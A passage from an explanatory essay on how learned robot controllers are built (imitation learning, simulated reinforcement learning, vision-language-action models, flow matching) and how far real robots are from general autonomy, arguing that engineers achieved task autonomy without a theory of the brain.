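With an error rate of one in a thousand, the limit is 0.1 bad decisions for a task of ten decisions, 10 for a task of a hundred, and 1,000 for a task of a thousand, at which point the theorem no longer rules out failure at every step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this quadratic growth to the policy's inability to recover from a mistake. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) constructs a case in which the error does grow this fast. Many real tasks are less sensitive to mistakes, but the result is a concern for general autonomy, which requires a robot to keep acting for a long time.

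The standard remedy is to collect corrections, usually with a method called DAgger, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes. Engineers let the trained policy control the robot, ask an expert for the right action in each situation it reached, add the answers to the data and train again. After a few rounds, the data include examples where the gripper is two centimetres to the left of the cup, along with the movement that brings it back.

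*How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) explains when this helps. Let *μ* be the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The limit becomes roughly *μεT*. For a thousand decisions, an error rate of one in a thousand and a *μ* of 5, the limit falls from 1,000 to 5. But if the robot drops the cup and breaks it, no expert can undo the mistake, so *μ* may be as large as *T*, in which case the new limit is no better than the old one. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) adds that some of the benefit engineers see from corrections may have nothing to do with the length of the task.

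### Trial and error in a simulator

Walking is hard to demonstrate, because nobody can teleoperate four legs over loose rock. Engineers usually train walking policies by reinforcement learning instead. The objective is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

π* = argmax<sub>π</sub> E[Σ *γ<sup>t</sup>r<sub>t</sub>*]

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t*, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its value.

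At first, the policy moves the robot more or less at random. When an action leads to more reward than expected, training makes the policy more likely to repeat it. Learning this way can take an enormous number of attempts. A robot that made 50 decisions a second would need 231 days to make a billion, and it would fall often. A simulator can run many copies of the robot at once, and simulated falls do no damage. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of robots in parallel and trained a policy for uneven ground in about twenty minutes.

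A simulator is never quite right, so a policy may come to rely on details that don't exist in the real world, as Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit relied on the quirks of one chip. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe an example in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*. Their simulated stairs had slightly sloping fronts, and the policy learned to use the slope, so it did badly on real stairs. The researchers rebuilt the simulated stairs from boxes with vertical sides.

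Engineers cannot find every such error, so they also randomise the simulated physics. Miki and colleagues varied the masses of the robot's body and legs, pushed it at random, and sometimes made the ground slippery. To score well across these variations, a policy cannot depend on one exact mass or level of friction. Such a policy has a good chance of coping with the real robot, whose mass and friction probably lie within the range.

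### From simulated robots to a mountain path

Miki and colleagues trained their controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, by simulating many ANYmals in parallel on slopes, steps and stairs. They made the terrain more difficult as the controller improved.

The main reward was for moving at the commanded speed. If the command was 1 metre a second, a robot moving at that speed earned 1 point per step, while one moving at 0.5 metres a second earned e<sup>−0.25</sup>, or about 0.78. The researchers subtracted points for slipping feet, knocked knees and violent joint movements. They adjusted these penalties by watching the simulated robot walk, using their own judgement of good walking but no theory of how nerves produce it.

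They trained two networks. The first, called the teacher, had information that no real robot has, including the exact shape of the ground, the friction under each foot and the force of every push. It learned by reinforcement learning. The second, called the student, received only what ANYmal's own sensors could provide, with deliberate errors added to its map of the ground. In 10 per cent of its training runs the errors were so large that the map was useless. The student learned by imitating the teacher, with a loss of the form

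loss = (student's action − teacher's action)² + (student's estimate of the surroundings − true surroundings)²

The student could reduce the second term only by inferring what it could not sense. If a foot sinks further than the map predicts, for example, the ground is probably soft. The student's network has a memory for such clues and a gate that controls how much the map influences its next action. During training, the student chose the path while the teacher supplied the right actions, which is how DAgger also keeps errors from compounding.

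Splitting the job this way was important because a network with only the real robot's sensors had failed to learn rough-ground walking by reinforcement learning in a reasonable time. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) reports this result from an earlier version.

Miki and colleagues then copied the student onto the real ANYmal without any further training, and it completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike without falling. The student outputs a target position for each of the twelve joints. A simpler program, called a PD controller, turns each target into a turning force:

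torque = *K<sub>p</sub>* × (target angle − current angle) − *K<sub>d</sub>* × joint speed

The PD controller's first term pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the second slows it like a damper. According to *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025), walking policies typically choose new targets 50 to 100 times a second, while the PD controller runs much faster.

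Neuroscience contributed one idea to the design. Each leg has a clock that repeats a basic stepping motion, and the policy changes the clock's speed and adjusts the joints. Miki and colleagues say the inspiration came from central pattern generators, which are circuits that produce rhythms in animals. One such circuit in the lobster has about thirty neurons. The design needed only the general idea of a rhythm that other signals can adjust. Lee and colleagues took the basic rate, 1.25 cycles a second, from an older controller that engineers had written.

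Lee and colleagues' robot also developed a reflex that nobody had programmed. When a foot caught on a step, the robot lifted it higher on the next swing. Animals have similar reflexes, and engineers used to program them into walking robots one at a time. This robot learned the reflex because tripping reduced its reward. The engineers didn't have to understand how an animal's spinal cord produces the reflex, or even decide that the robot should have one. This is direct evidence against the necessity premise for one component of autonomy.

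### Models that take pictures and words

ANYmal's walking policy follows commands for speed and direction, but a household robot has to follow an instruction in words and find the right object. Engineers increasingly use vision-language-action models for this. These neural networks take camera images and a written instruction as input and output robot movements.

Training begins with an existing vision-language model, trained on images and text, largely from the web, to do things like describe photographs and answer questions about them. This model hasn't been trained to control a robot, but it can recognise a cup and has learned that people put dirty ones in the sink. Engineers then train it further on robot data, so it doesn't have to learn about cups from robot demonstrations alone.

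*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a model from the company Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion weights. Around 4 billion come from Gemma 3, an open Google model that handles images and text. Another 860 million belong to a smaller network, the action expert, which produces the movements. Most of the company's robots run at 50 control steps a second.

The company's earlier papers indicate how much data such models need. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. Black and colleagues had only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots working in real homes, and 97.6 per cent of the examples in their first training phase came from other sources, such as robots bolted to tables and pictures from the web.

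For π0.7, Ai and colleagues added videos filmed from a person's point of view and recordings of earlier models' attempts, including failures. Bad examples can ruin imitation learning because the policy copies them too, so the researchers labelled recordings with their speed, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. When they run the robot, they ask for fast work, quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality recordings could make a model trained without the labels worse, while the model trained with them kept improving. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company considers this training recipe more important than the network's design.

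This takes a great deal of human labour. For one comparison, the company chose ten teleoperators from the most experienced 2 per cent of its operators, which implies that it had at least 500. The ten had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots.

### From random numbers to a movement

π0.7 doesn't choose one movement at a time. It outputs a chunk of 50 steps, which is one second of movement, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new chunk. Chunks give smoother movement and reduce the number of decisions. A five-minute task has 15,000 control steps, but only 600 decisions if the robot carries out 25 steps each time. As *T* is squared in Ross and Bagnell's limit, this could help a lot, although each decision is also harder to get right. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* notes that engineers often justify chunks in this way.

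A network that outputs movements directly can fail when several different movements would work. Suppose half of the demonstrators reach round the left of a glass (−1) and half reach round the right (+1). If training minimises the squared error, the best single output is the average, 0, and the robot knocks the glass over.

Flow matching avoids this by starting from random numbers and gradually turning them into one of the good movements. Let *A* be a recorded chunk, *ε* a chunk of random noise (not the error rate above), and *τ* a number between 0 and 1. *AdaVLA* (2026) describes a straight path from the noise to the recorded movement:

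*A<sub>τ</sub>* = (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*

As *τ* goes from 0 to 1, *A<sub>τ</sub>* moves from *ε* to *A* at a constant velocity of *A* − *ε*. The network *v<sub>θ</sub>* learns to predict that velocity from a point on the path and the robot's observation *o*:

loss = average of ‖*v<sub>θ</sub>*(*A<sub>τ</sub>*, *τ*, *o*) − (*A* − *ε*)‖²

If the recorded target for a single joint is 1.0 and the noise is 0.2, the correct velocity is 0.8. After training, the robot starts from fresh noise and takes a few small steps in the predicted direction. Five steps from 0.2 would each add 0.8 ÷ 5 = 0.16, giving 0.36, 0.52, 0.68, 0.84 and 1.0. In the glass example, different random starts lead to the left or the right, and few end in the middle.

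Engineers are still changing the details. *A1* (2026) trains more often on the noisy end of the path, as Physical Intelligence did in its first model. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the robot's most recent movements instead of noise. These choices affect speed and accuracy, and engineers can test them on a robot without asking whether a brain does anything similar.

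### Practice and prediction

A robot that only imitates people is unlikely to become much better than they are. Amin and colleagues therefore let their robots practise. People marked each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took control to correct a mistake.

The researchers trained a second network to estimate, from the camera images and the instruction, how many more steps the robot would need to finish. They used the estimates to give each action a score, called the advantage. Suppose the network predicts 200 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The robot is on course to finish in 170 steps instead of 200, so the action's score is +30. If the robot drops the shirt and the second prediction is 260, the score is 200 − 50 − 260 = −110.

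They then trained the policy on all the actions, good and bad, each labeled by whether its advantage was high enough to count as an improvement. After training, they gave the policy the "improvement" label to get the better actions. This more than doubled the number of successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks. Ai and colleagues later used recordings of the improved robots to train π0.7.

Another way to use experience is to train a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. To plan with one, a robot proposes many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and carries out the beginning of the best one before planning again. In 2025 Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta did this with V-JEPA 2, which they had trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, the system chose the movements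 whose predicted result came closest to that picture.

π0.7 uses a world model differently. A separate 14-billion-weight network, which began as an image generator, draws what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later if all goes well. The policy then has to find movements that lead from the present view to the drawn one. Ai and colleagues compare this to inverse dynamics, the kind of problem the virtual rat's network had to solve. The policy can also work without the drawings.

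Planning with a world model broadly resembles Hawkins's description of the brain, which included predicting what the senses will detect after each movement. But control engineers have long used equations to predict the results of possible actions, and a world model replaces those equations with a trained network. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that engineers needed neuroscience to think of planning this way.

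### "Put the cup in the sink"

Black and colleagues had a robot put dishes in the sink in a home that was not in its training data. The steps below follow the account of π0.7, which is more detailed. They describe a two-armed robot standing within reach of a cup and the sink.

1. Three cameras, one facing forward and one on each wrist, take pictures. The software shrinks each to 448 × 448 pixels, which makes about 600,000 numbers per picture. It adds the positions of the joints, and can include views from the last few seconds as a short memory.
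2. A high-level network, built on the same design as the policy, turns "put the cup in the sink" into a first subtask, such as "pick up the cup".
3. The world model draws the next goal, perhaps a gripper closed around the cup. This takes about 1.25 seconds on four powerful graphics processors, so the robot gets a new drawing only when the subtask changes or four seconds have passed.
4. The policy's image encoder turns the pictures into lists of numbers. The 4-billion-weight network combines these with the instruction, the subtask, the joint positions and the request for fast work without mistakes.
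5. The action expert starts with random numbers. Each arm has six joints and a gripper, so 50 steps for two arms require 50 × 14 = 700 numbers. Five rounds of flow matching turn them into one second of movement.
6. The PD controller drives the motors towards each target in turn. If an elbow should be at 0.50 radians and is at 0.45, a *K<sub>p</sub>* of 40 gives a torque of 2 newton-metres, minus whatever the damping term takes off. (The 40 is only an illustration.)
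7. After 15 or 25 steps the policy calculates a new chunk from new pictures. This takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds, and the robot keeps moving on the old chunk in the meantime.
8. Once the gripper holds the cup, the high-level network moves on to a subtask such as "place the cup in the sink", and the process repeats until the gripper lets go.

If the cup starts to slip just after the policy has taken in a set of pictures, the robot may carry on for another 0.3 to 0.5 seconds before it takes in the next set, and it then needs time to calculate. Its response could take from a third of a second to nearly two-thirds, whereas a person's hand starts to change course within about 150 milliseconds. The model's inputs are pictures and joint positions, so it has no direct sense of touch to detect the slip sooner.

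The high-level network learned its subtasks from written descriptions of recordings, and the policy learned its movements mainly from people operating robots, so no step required anyone to know how a person picks up a cup.

### What came from brains and what came from engineering

The designers of these systems did borrow from the study of animals, though mostly long ago and in outline.

| Part | Where it came from | Knowledge of brains it required |
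|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | A simplified model of the nerve cell from 1943 | Neurons combine inputs and fire past a threshold |
| Convolution | Recordings from the visual cortex of cats | How some cells respond to edges |
| Learning from reward predictions | Animal psychology and the mathematics of control | None about neurons at first |
| ANYmal's stepping clock | Central pattern generators | Such circuits exist |
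| Adjusting weights to reduce an error | Calculus | None |
| Transformer, the type of network inside π0.7 | Machine translation | None |
| Flow matching | Research on generating images and other data | None |
| Randomised physics, teacher and student | Simulation and machine learning | None |
| PD controller | Control engineering | None |

The artificial neuron is the most important loan. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as switches that fire when enough inputs are active. Modern networks keep only part of that idea. Each unit calculates

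output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

where the *x*'s are its inputs, the *w*'s are weights, *b* is a constant and *f* is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training finds the weights. Without this idea from 1943, π0.7 would not exist in anything like its present form, but the idea didn't require an explanation of how neurons work together to produce behaviour.

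Convolution has become less important. π0.7's image encoder cuts pictures into patches, like the Google network that didn't use convolution. Lee and colleagues' student network uses convolution, but it slides its weights along a history of the robot's own movements, a use that has little to do with a cat's visual cortex.

Reward prediction is the most interesting case, because much of the influence ran the other way. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a rule that learns from the difference between what a system expected and what happened:

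prediction error = reward + *γ* × (new prediction) − (old prediction)

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto based temporal-difference learning, a rule for learning to predict rewards, on psychologists' experiments with animals that learn to expect food after a signal, rather than on recordings of neurons. By 1992 Gerald Tesauro had used a rule of this kind to train a strong backgammon program. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire much as the rule predicts, more when a reward is better than expected and less when it fails to arrive. The rule, which engineers already had, helped neuroscientists make sense of their recordings.

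None of the methods above depends on a further discovery about brains. A defender of the necessity premise could reply that the designers would have failed without the ideas they borrowed from the study of brains. That may be true of the artificial neuron, but engineers already have that knowledge.

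## What learned robots can do and where they fail

In 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half marathon faster than any person has, and driverless taxis gave hundreds of thousands of rides a week. But nobody could buy a robot that would clean an unfamiliar kitchen unaided. The engineers who built these machines had no theory of how brains produce behaviour, so the robots' performance is the most direct test of the premise that autonomous robots require an understanding of the brain.

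Companies run most tests of their own robots and choose which videos to release. A peer-reviewed paper is more reliable, even when a company's employees wrote it, because other scientists have checked its methods. The best evidence comes from tests designed by someone other than the robot's maker, but few exist.

For the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, graded 14 tasks by what the best robot of any shape could do without human control in February 2026:

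| Grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |
| In pilot use | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Works in the lab | Sorting parcels; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Works in the lab with severe limits | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
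| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |

The top two grades include all three navigation tasks but only one task that involves handling objects. All seven tasks in the bottom two grades require a robot to use its hands or grippers.

### Why 99 per cent reliability is not enough

Suppose a chore has *n* steps and the robot completes each one with probability *p*, regardless of how the others went. The probability of finishing the chore without an error is

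*pⁿ*

If a task has 100 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will complete all of them about 37 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>). To finish 90 per cent of the time, it must succeed at each step about 99.9 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>1/100</sup>).

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost never |
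| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A robot can also finish more chores by correcting its mistakes. If it makes an error in 1 per cent of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of them, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave a lasting error, and it again finishes 90 per cent of its 100-step chores. This works only for mistakes the robot can undo, such as dropping a towel, and not for those it can't, such as breaking a glass.

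Real errors also tend to occur together. A robot that can't see well in dim light may fail at nearly every step in one kitchen and succeed at nearly every step in another. A robot with a high average success rate can therefore still be useless in some homes.

### Walking and running

Miki and colleagues described ANYmal's mountain hike in a peer-reviewed paper. The hike showed that a trained policy can handle rough ground outside the simulator, but a person or another program still has to decide where the robot goes.

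ANYmals using the same controller also found their own way in the 2021 final of the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams had an hour to find objects such as backpacks in tunnels and caves they had never seen. One person per team could send the robots instructions when there was radio contact. The team with the ANYmals won, which is good evidence of task autonomy in unfamiliar surroundings, with some human supervision.

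The Beijing half marathon in April 2026 tested endurance on a familiar route. A humanoid called Lightning, from the phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, averaging about 25 kilometres an hour. The human record is about 57 minutes, and the best robot in 2025 took 2 hours and 40 minutes. According to AP's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), Lightning navigated autonomously, as did the Honor robots in second and third place.

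A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. But according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), the rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, so the robot's official time was about 57 minutes and 59 seconds.

Most entrants used remote control. When registration closed in March, only 38 per cent of the teams had entered the autonomous category (Beijing government, *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course*, 2026), and even there people could intervene in four specified situations (Li, 2026). The course had 22 turns and slopes of up to 8 per cent (Zhou, 2026, in *Letter from China*), but the robots had a map of it and their teams had rehearsed. Support crews followed the robots, and a Lightning robot hit a barricade, fell and waited for its handlers to stand it up (Scientific American, *A robot ran a half marathon faster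 than a human*, 2026).

Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, told the magazine that the robots had "specialized autonomy", like a car that can follow its lane. He would have been more interested in seeing a robot get through a crowded market in an unfamiliar place without hitting anyone. Rodney Brooks called the race a publicity stunt and warned that people who see a robot do one thing well assume it has a person's general competence. His warning is right, but the race showed that a humanoid can now run for most of an hour without overheating or breaking.

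At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, two robots beat Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds for 100 metres, according to Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that the winner on the last day took less than nine seconds. Running in a straight line requires excellent balance and motors, but very few decisions.

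Robot footballers have improved too since Michael Häusser showed them falling over in 2016. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), the roboticist Joydeep Biswas said that the humanoids at RoboCup, the robot football world cup, no longer fall as much and can play without people following them around. Most now walk with controllers trained in simulation. Biswas credits better hardware, algorithms and training, and does not mention advances in neuroscience. The competition's trustees play against the robots each year and still don't find it hard, although Biswas says it is getting less easy.

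### Flying

Autonomous drones have beaten human champions at racing under fairly strict conditions. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann, Davide Scaramuzza and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Swift steered itself using an onboard camera and computer. The researchers had trained its policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. In four of its ten defeats it collided with its opponent, in four it hit a gate, and in two it was slower than the human pilot.

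The human pilots had a week to practise on the course, and Swift had trained on a simulated version of it, so neither was flying anywhere unfamiliar. The human pilots were also more robust, since they could carry on after a crash if the drone still worked, whereas Swift had not learned to recover from one.

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, using a single camera, beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. This result is more independent because the drone's makers did not organise the event. Both drones had task autonomy for racing, since they flew without human help.

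### Driving and other navigation

The public has tested driverless taxis on a far larger scale. In a peer-reviewed paper in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries. The second figure is less certain because serious crashes are rare. Waymo later extended the comparison on its website to the 127 million miles its cars had driven up to September 2025, with similar results.

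All the researchers worked for the company, but outsiders can check much of the data because US regulators require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars. The peer-reviewed data cover too few miles to compare death rates. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.7 deaths over the 56.7 million miles studied, so even zero deaths would be weak evidence that the driverless cars are less deadly.

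Waymo maps its service areas in detail before it carries passengers there, and its cars can request advice from remote staff. The low crash rate is therefore a result of the car, the map and the staff combined. It shows that a machine can drive in ordinary traffic, among unpredictable people and vehicles, but not that the same machine could do so in an unmapped city.

Other robots work with less help in emptier places. Rivière and Denain describe a small underwater vehicle that inspects pipes at depths of up to 300 metres, and thousands of self-driving mining trucks that need little human oversight. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, where radio signals take minutes to arrive, so nobody on Earth could pilot it. Engineers programmed many of these machines conventionally instead of training them. These machines count equally against the claim that autonomy requires a theory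 of the brain, because engineers built them without one too.

Robots on public streets do less well. Wheeled delivery robots are generally reliable but occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. Even the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery, so a robot that had to look after itself for weeks would need to find and use chargers.

### Handling objects at work

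Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that takes items from storage and puts them into compartments. It handles both hard objects such as books and easily crushed ones such as bags of sweets, at close to human speed, and calls in a person when it can't handle an item. Rivière and Denain interviewed roboticists and estimate that such warehouse robots are more than 99 per cent reliable, and possibly 99.9 per cent. That estimate is plausible, since warehouses use these robots commercially, but it does not come from published trials.

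Even successful warehouse robots have narrow abilities. Vulcan works in an area without people and can barely move from its spot. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

The American company Figure filmed its humanoid sorting parcels for an hour without cuts. This is better evidence than most company videos, which are short and heavily edited. Figure claimed 95 per cent accuracy, and the robot worked at about a quarter of the speed of an average employee. It handled only types of parcel it had seen before.

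The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids attach connectors to battery packs at human speed with 99 per cent reliability. If accurate, this is impressive, because the connectors are on flexible cables that twist and sag. A research robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector without failure, but took 27 seconds for each. No robot has yet tried to connect all the cables inside a cramped computer case.

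Figure also says its robots spent about eleven months at BMW's factory in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. Zhou reports that AgiBot, a Chinese company, live-streamed its robots working an eight-hour shift on a tablet assembly line. A live stream makes failures harder to hide, but viewers can't tell from it whether someone is controlling the robots. In both cases, the robots repeated one job in a place arranged for it.

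Three Chinese makers of general-purpose robots each shipped more than 1,000 in 2025, and two of them shipped more than 5,000, according to AP. These figures include robots that people steer. Agility Robotics co-founder Jonathan Hurst said his company has spent much of the past two years making its humanoid, Digit, safe to operate in a warehouse. Biswas thinks a humanoid is the best robot for very few jobs today, because a wheeled base is more stable and easier to control.

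### Handling objects at home

Black and colleagues' robot put things away, dropped clothes into laundry baskets and made beds in homes that were not in its training data. Its model had trained on data from about 104 homes, and it did almost as well in the new homes as a model trained in the test homes. This is one of the best signs that a learned skill can carry over to a new place. But Rivière and Denain note that the robot often failed on its first attempt. Physical Intelligence, which developed the model, also ran the tests.

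Laundry shows the trade-off between variety and reliability. A later Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. The company reports success rates of 95 per cent for T-shirts and shorts and 75 per cent for harder items such as jeans. At 95 per cent per garment, the robot would fold a load of 20 T-shirts without a failure only about 36 per cent of the time.

DYNA Robotics, another American company, achieved higher reliability with simpler items. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with a success rate of 99.4 per cent, or about five failures. Over three months, a DYNA robot at a laundry folded more than 200,000 towels for ten businesses, and 99 per cent passed a quality check. No robot has yet folded a household's range of clothes as reliably.

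Robots have done parts of cleaning a kitchen, but none has done the whole job. Figure's robot loads a dishwasher, adds detergent and starts it, but handles only larger items, not knives and forks. Physical Intelligence's robots wipe surfaces and scrub a greasy pan. People deal with nearly full dishwashers and food dried onto plates every day, but the companies have not tested how their robots handle either.

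Cooking is further behind. A pair of robotic arms called Zippy grills meat for professional chefs, but people peel and cut the ingredients first. No general-purpose robot has made a pasta dish or a salad. Nobody has shown a cooking robot learning a new recipe from a handful of demonstrations.

Google DeepMind's robots have plugged cables into the front of a computer and laced a shoe at about a quarter of human speed, but the company did not show the robot lacing a different shoe. Rivière and Denain found that most other demonstrations also lacked this kind of test, and they advise readers not to assume that a skill transfers unless someone has tested it.

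Broad training seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute trained a model on many tasks, adjusted it for each one, and compared it with specialist models trained on a single task. In 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the broadly trained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly every task. This is encouraging for general autonomy, but the model still needed examples of each task.

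Some roboticists think useful robot hands are a long way off. Michelle Lee, whose company adapts general-purpose robots made by others for laboratory work, had suggested that humanoids could be in laboratories within three years. In Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026), Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, dismissed this as science fiction because nobody is close to reproducing human dexterity. Lee then said that matching human dexterity would take five to ten years and that her company would start with easier work.

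### The household Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, set 15 household tasks that he thought robots could not yet do, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events. The robot had to work autonomously and take no more than ten times as long as Holson did, and the entrant had to submit an uncut video at normal speed.

IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October by getting a robot through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds. In December, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) showed robots turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich, using a key, washing a greasy pan and going through a self-closing door. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks. The company demonstrated peeling an orange but does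 not count it because the robot used a tool, which the rules forbid.

Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. He cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. His surprise is good evidence that even specialists can underestimate learned robots. He was especially surprised that the robots had no force sensors. They judged how hard they were pressing from their wrist cameras.

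The results are less impressive as evidence of reliability. Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of 52 per cent. Holson's rules require only one successful video, which a robot with that success rate can produce in about two attempts on average. If it had to make a sandwich, wash a pan and wipe the counter, with a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at each task, it would complete all three only 14 per cent of the time.

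The company also trained the robots on these exact tasks, using new demonstrations for each one, less than nine hours' worth in most cases. A similar model without the earlier robot training completed none of the tasks. Its average progress, measured by steps completed or in other ways, was 9 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the model with that training. The robots could clearly reuse some of what they had learned earlier, but they could not do the new tasks without demonstrations.

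Holson himself warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. He expects it to take a long time to get from a video to a product, and points out that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009 but he could not buy a ride until 2024.

In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed that its robot had peeled an orange without tools and had beaten Physical Intelligence's times for the key and sock tasks, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place* (2026). If the claim is true, the only gold-medal task left is to turn the sleeve of a dress shirt the right way out, button the shirt and hang it up. Holson had guessed that it would be three to ten years before a robot could do this. He has since published a harder set of challenges.

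### Tests that the robots' makers did not design

Robots usually do worse when people other than their developers test them. In 2025 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of an early Physical Intelligence model in their own laboratory, without training it on their tasks. On average it completed about 42 per cent of a task. That model is now old, and its makers had not prepared it for that laboratory, but a robot with general autonomy would have to work without such preparation.

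Stanford University's BEHAVIOR Challenge tests simulated robots on 50 long household tasks. The winning entry in 2025, which was built on a Physical Intelligence model, scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished tasks. The simulator's imperfect physics can unfairly lower a robot's score, but every team gets the same kitchens and scoring.

The World Humanoid Robot Games also included practical events, in which the robots did less well than in the sprints. The Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) lists nine areas of real-world use, including household tasks, industrial work and emergency rescue. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that the robots struggled to hammer nails. Notebookcheck's *Humanoids flop in first real firefighting drill* (2026) reports that human firefighters did far better than the robots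 in a firefighting event.

Roberts thinks these events were more revealing because small things went wrong. A cable lay at the wrong angle, or a package shifted, and the robot had to notice the problem and recover without help. He considers this the hardest part of any complex task.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which many governments support, covers AI in general rather than robots. Its January 2025 edition reported that general-purpose AI could not yet use robots to do useful household tasks. Robots then began tidying bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, but the February 2026 edition still describes leading AI systems as prone to fail at reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks, both of which matter a great deal for a household robot.

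### How much people still help

Companies seldom publish how much of a robot's work a remote operator does. Remote operators supplement what Deccan Herald calls NEO's "limited autonomy", and Rivière and Denain think its plant-watering demonstration was not autonomous. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required a remote operator.

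Robots can be profitable even if they can't work alone for a day. If each robot needs three minutes of help an hour, one operator could in principle look after 20 of them, provided they didn't all need help at once. Sales figures and months of commercial use are therefore weak evidence of general autonomy unless the company also reports how often people step in.

### Comparing the results with general autonomy

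General autonomy requires varied goals, unfamiliar surroundings, long periods and no human help, all at once. Each of these robots meets some of the conditions:

| Robot | Varied goals | Unfamiliar surroundings | Time alone | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, Subterranean Challenge | No, searching | Yes | Up to an hour | One supervisor per team |
| Half-marathon winner | No, running | No, a mapped course | 50 minutes | Allowed in four situations |
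| Swift | No, racing | No, a known course | Minutes | None during a race |
| Waymo taxi | No, driving | New traffic on mapped roads | Hours | Occasional remote advice |
| DYNA's napkin folder | No, folding | Partly | 24 hours | None during the test |
| Physical Intelligence's home robots | Several chores | Yes, in some tests | Minutes | People choose the chores |
| NEO | Many chores | Yes | Varies | Remote operators |
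| Honeybee, for comparison | Yes, within limits | Yes | About two weeks of foraging | None |

None of the robots described here has general autonomy, but several have task autonomy, which their engineers achieved without a theory of how any brain does the same job. The claim that robots can't be autonomous at all until scientists understand the brain is therefore wrong. These results do not refute the necessity premise, though, because it concerns only general autonomy.

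The robots' failures don't confirm the premise that autonomy requires a principle only brain science can supply. They would look the same if robots instead lacked better hands and more training data. Physical Intelligence's home tests are the most awkward results for the premise's supporters, who might have expected several chores in unfamiliar homes to be out of reach.

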